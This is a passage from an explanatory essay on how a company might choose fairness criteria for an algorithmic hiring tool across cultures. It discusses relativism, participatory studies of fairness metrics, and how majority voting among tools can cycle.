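The company would also have to decide which culture each applicant belongs to, and Wong, who half agreed with his mother, would be hard to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty for relativists. People belong to religious, ethnic and political groups whose values may conflict, and deciding which group counts is itself a moral question. An employer that chose a metric based on each applicant's culture would have to decide that question on the applicant's behalf.

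For a single pool of applicants, the company needs a single set of weights, which both communities can help choose. For instance, the company could scale the weights 2, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1 to the same total and then average them. The result is equivalent to about 1.43, 1, 1, so the company would choose the equal-PPV tool. Without the scaling, a community could gain influence just by writing down larger numbers. The communities might prefer to negotiate the weights instead.

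### One procedure with local weights

Under the remaining policy, the company follows the same steps everywhere but lets people in each place set the weights. It tells them the base rates and the gaps that each available tool would leave. It excludes tools that fail a common minimum standard, such as a limit on the total number of mistakes, which would rule out the tool that flags everyone. People in each place then choose the weights for each pool of applicants, and the company repeats the process when base rates change.

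This policy resembles Wong's combination of universal limits and local priorities, but a universalist could support it just as well. Unlike a fixed metric, it also allows for differences in circumstances. On the evidence so far, it is the most defensible of the three, though it places heavy demands on the people the company consults.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) offers a common framework that people could fill in locally by specifying what counts as a harm or benefit, which characteristics should make no difference to who receives it, and which can justify a difference. Under this framework, a system is fair if people who are alike in the characteristics that can justify a difference face the same distribution of harms and benefits, whichever group they belong to.

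The framework is for systems that generate text or images, but its definition also fits the hiring tool. If the benefit is being shortlisted and only whether people are qualified can justify a difference, the definition amounts to equalized odds. If nothing can justify a difference, it amounts to demographic parity. If the benefit is succeeding in the job and the comparison is among people on the shortlist, it amounts to predictive parity. People who fill in the framework differently will therefore still face the conflict between the criteria. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't resolve such disagreements. They aim to make the assumptions explicit so that experts and affected communities can discuss them.

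Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) also tried a way to organise that discussion in *EARN Fairness*, with 18 people who had no background in AI. Each participant first had an individual session with an interactive program that explained eight metrics using a credit-rating model. Participants ranked their three favourite metrics, said how much unfairness they would tolerate, and gave their reasons. They then met in teams to review the definitions and negotiate a shared metric, which they could choose from the eight or define themselves.

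How people express their priorities can affect the result. In the prototype that Luo, Ghanta and colleagues built, people could require several metrics at once, rank them, or give each one a weight from 0 to 1. Suppose people will tolerate a gap of up to 10 points in PPV and in each error rate. If they require both predictive parity and equalized odds, they reject all three tools for groups A and B. If they rank predictive parity first and turn to equalized odds only when no tool meets it, they get the equal-PPV tool. If they weight all three gaps equally, they get the equal-error tool. A company that used different formats in different countries could easily mistake the effect of the format for a cultural difference.

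Individuals differ in how much unfairness they tolerate, too. In the Glasgow study where most participants used different metrics for different characteristics, Luo and colleagues also found that people set strict but different limits on unfairness.

### What local consultation can decide

Local people are well placed to say which groups the company should compare and which mistakes do the most harm where they live. In a country without unemployment benefits, they may care more about qualified applicants who miss out on a job. They can also reject the use of prediction altogether. But a vote can't make incompatible criteria compatible or establish whether the company's records are accurate.

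A vote also doesn't show that a weighting is morally acceptable. A majority might decide to ignore mistakes that affect only a minority, and both Wong and a universalist could object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing theories that base morality on bargaining, that an agreement may carry little authority if some people had much more power than others. For the hiring tool, it would matter whether job applicants took part or only employers did.

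The company also has to be careful about whether it asks applicants what they consider fair or what their culture considers fair. The answers might differ, as they did for similar questions about local customs. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations where a personal preference conflicts with a local custom, such as deciding whether to start eating before the host. They asked what each person would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow their own preference than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were less willing.

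Participants agreed least about situations set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people notice more variety in a culture they know well and rely on simpler ideas about unfamiliar ones. The questions were about etiquette, not hiring, but a head office abroad could easily make the same mistake and assume that a country has a single view of fairness. Asking a language model instead of local people may not help. The six models that Borah and colleagues tested, most of them small, often matched the majority's answer but were poor at identifying the situations that divided people, with a best correlation of only 0.24.

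Disagreement inside a country also raises the problem of what to say to the people who lose. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a few Confucian families in the mostly individualistic United States. If a group's prevailing norms determine what is true for its members, these families seem to be mistaken just because they are outnumbered. Wong could answer that their values are correct relative to the Confucian tradition, but the families also belong to American society, and he doesn't explain what is true for them when the two conflict. A fair say would give them some reason to accept the result, but people don't usually hold their values because a procedure produced them. A company, unlike Wong, only needs a decision that applicants have reason to accept, and it can reach one without claiming that the losing side was wrong about fairness.

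Sometimes no tool may be the first choice of a majority. In a hypothetical country, 40 percent of people have the weights 2, 1, 1, 35 percent have 1, 1, 3, and 25 percent have 1, 1, 1. With base rates of 50 and 30 percent, the equal-PPV tool gets the most first choices and the equal-error tool gets the fewest. But in a vote between just two tools, the equal-error tool would beat the equal-PPV tool by 60 percent to 40, and the equal-selection tool by 65 to 35. Choosing the tool with the most first choices would therefore mean choosing one that most people think is worse than an available alternative.

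If group B's base rate rises to 40 percent and nobody's weights change, majority voting no longer gives a stable answer:

| Vote between two tools | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates against equal PPV | Equal error rates wins, 60 to 40 |
| Equal PPV against equal selection | Equal PPV wins, 65 to 35 |
| Equal selection against equal error rates | Equal selection wins, 75 to 25 |

Whichever tool the country adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. The country needs a further rule to choose one, such as adding up everyone's scores or voting in a fixed order, and different rules can select different tools. The company therefore can't determine the right choice from the country's values alone, even if it knows exactly what every citizen thinks.
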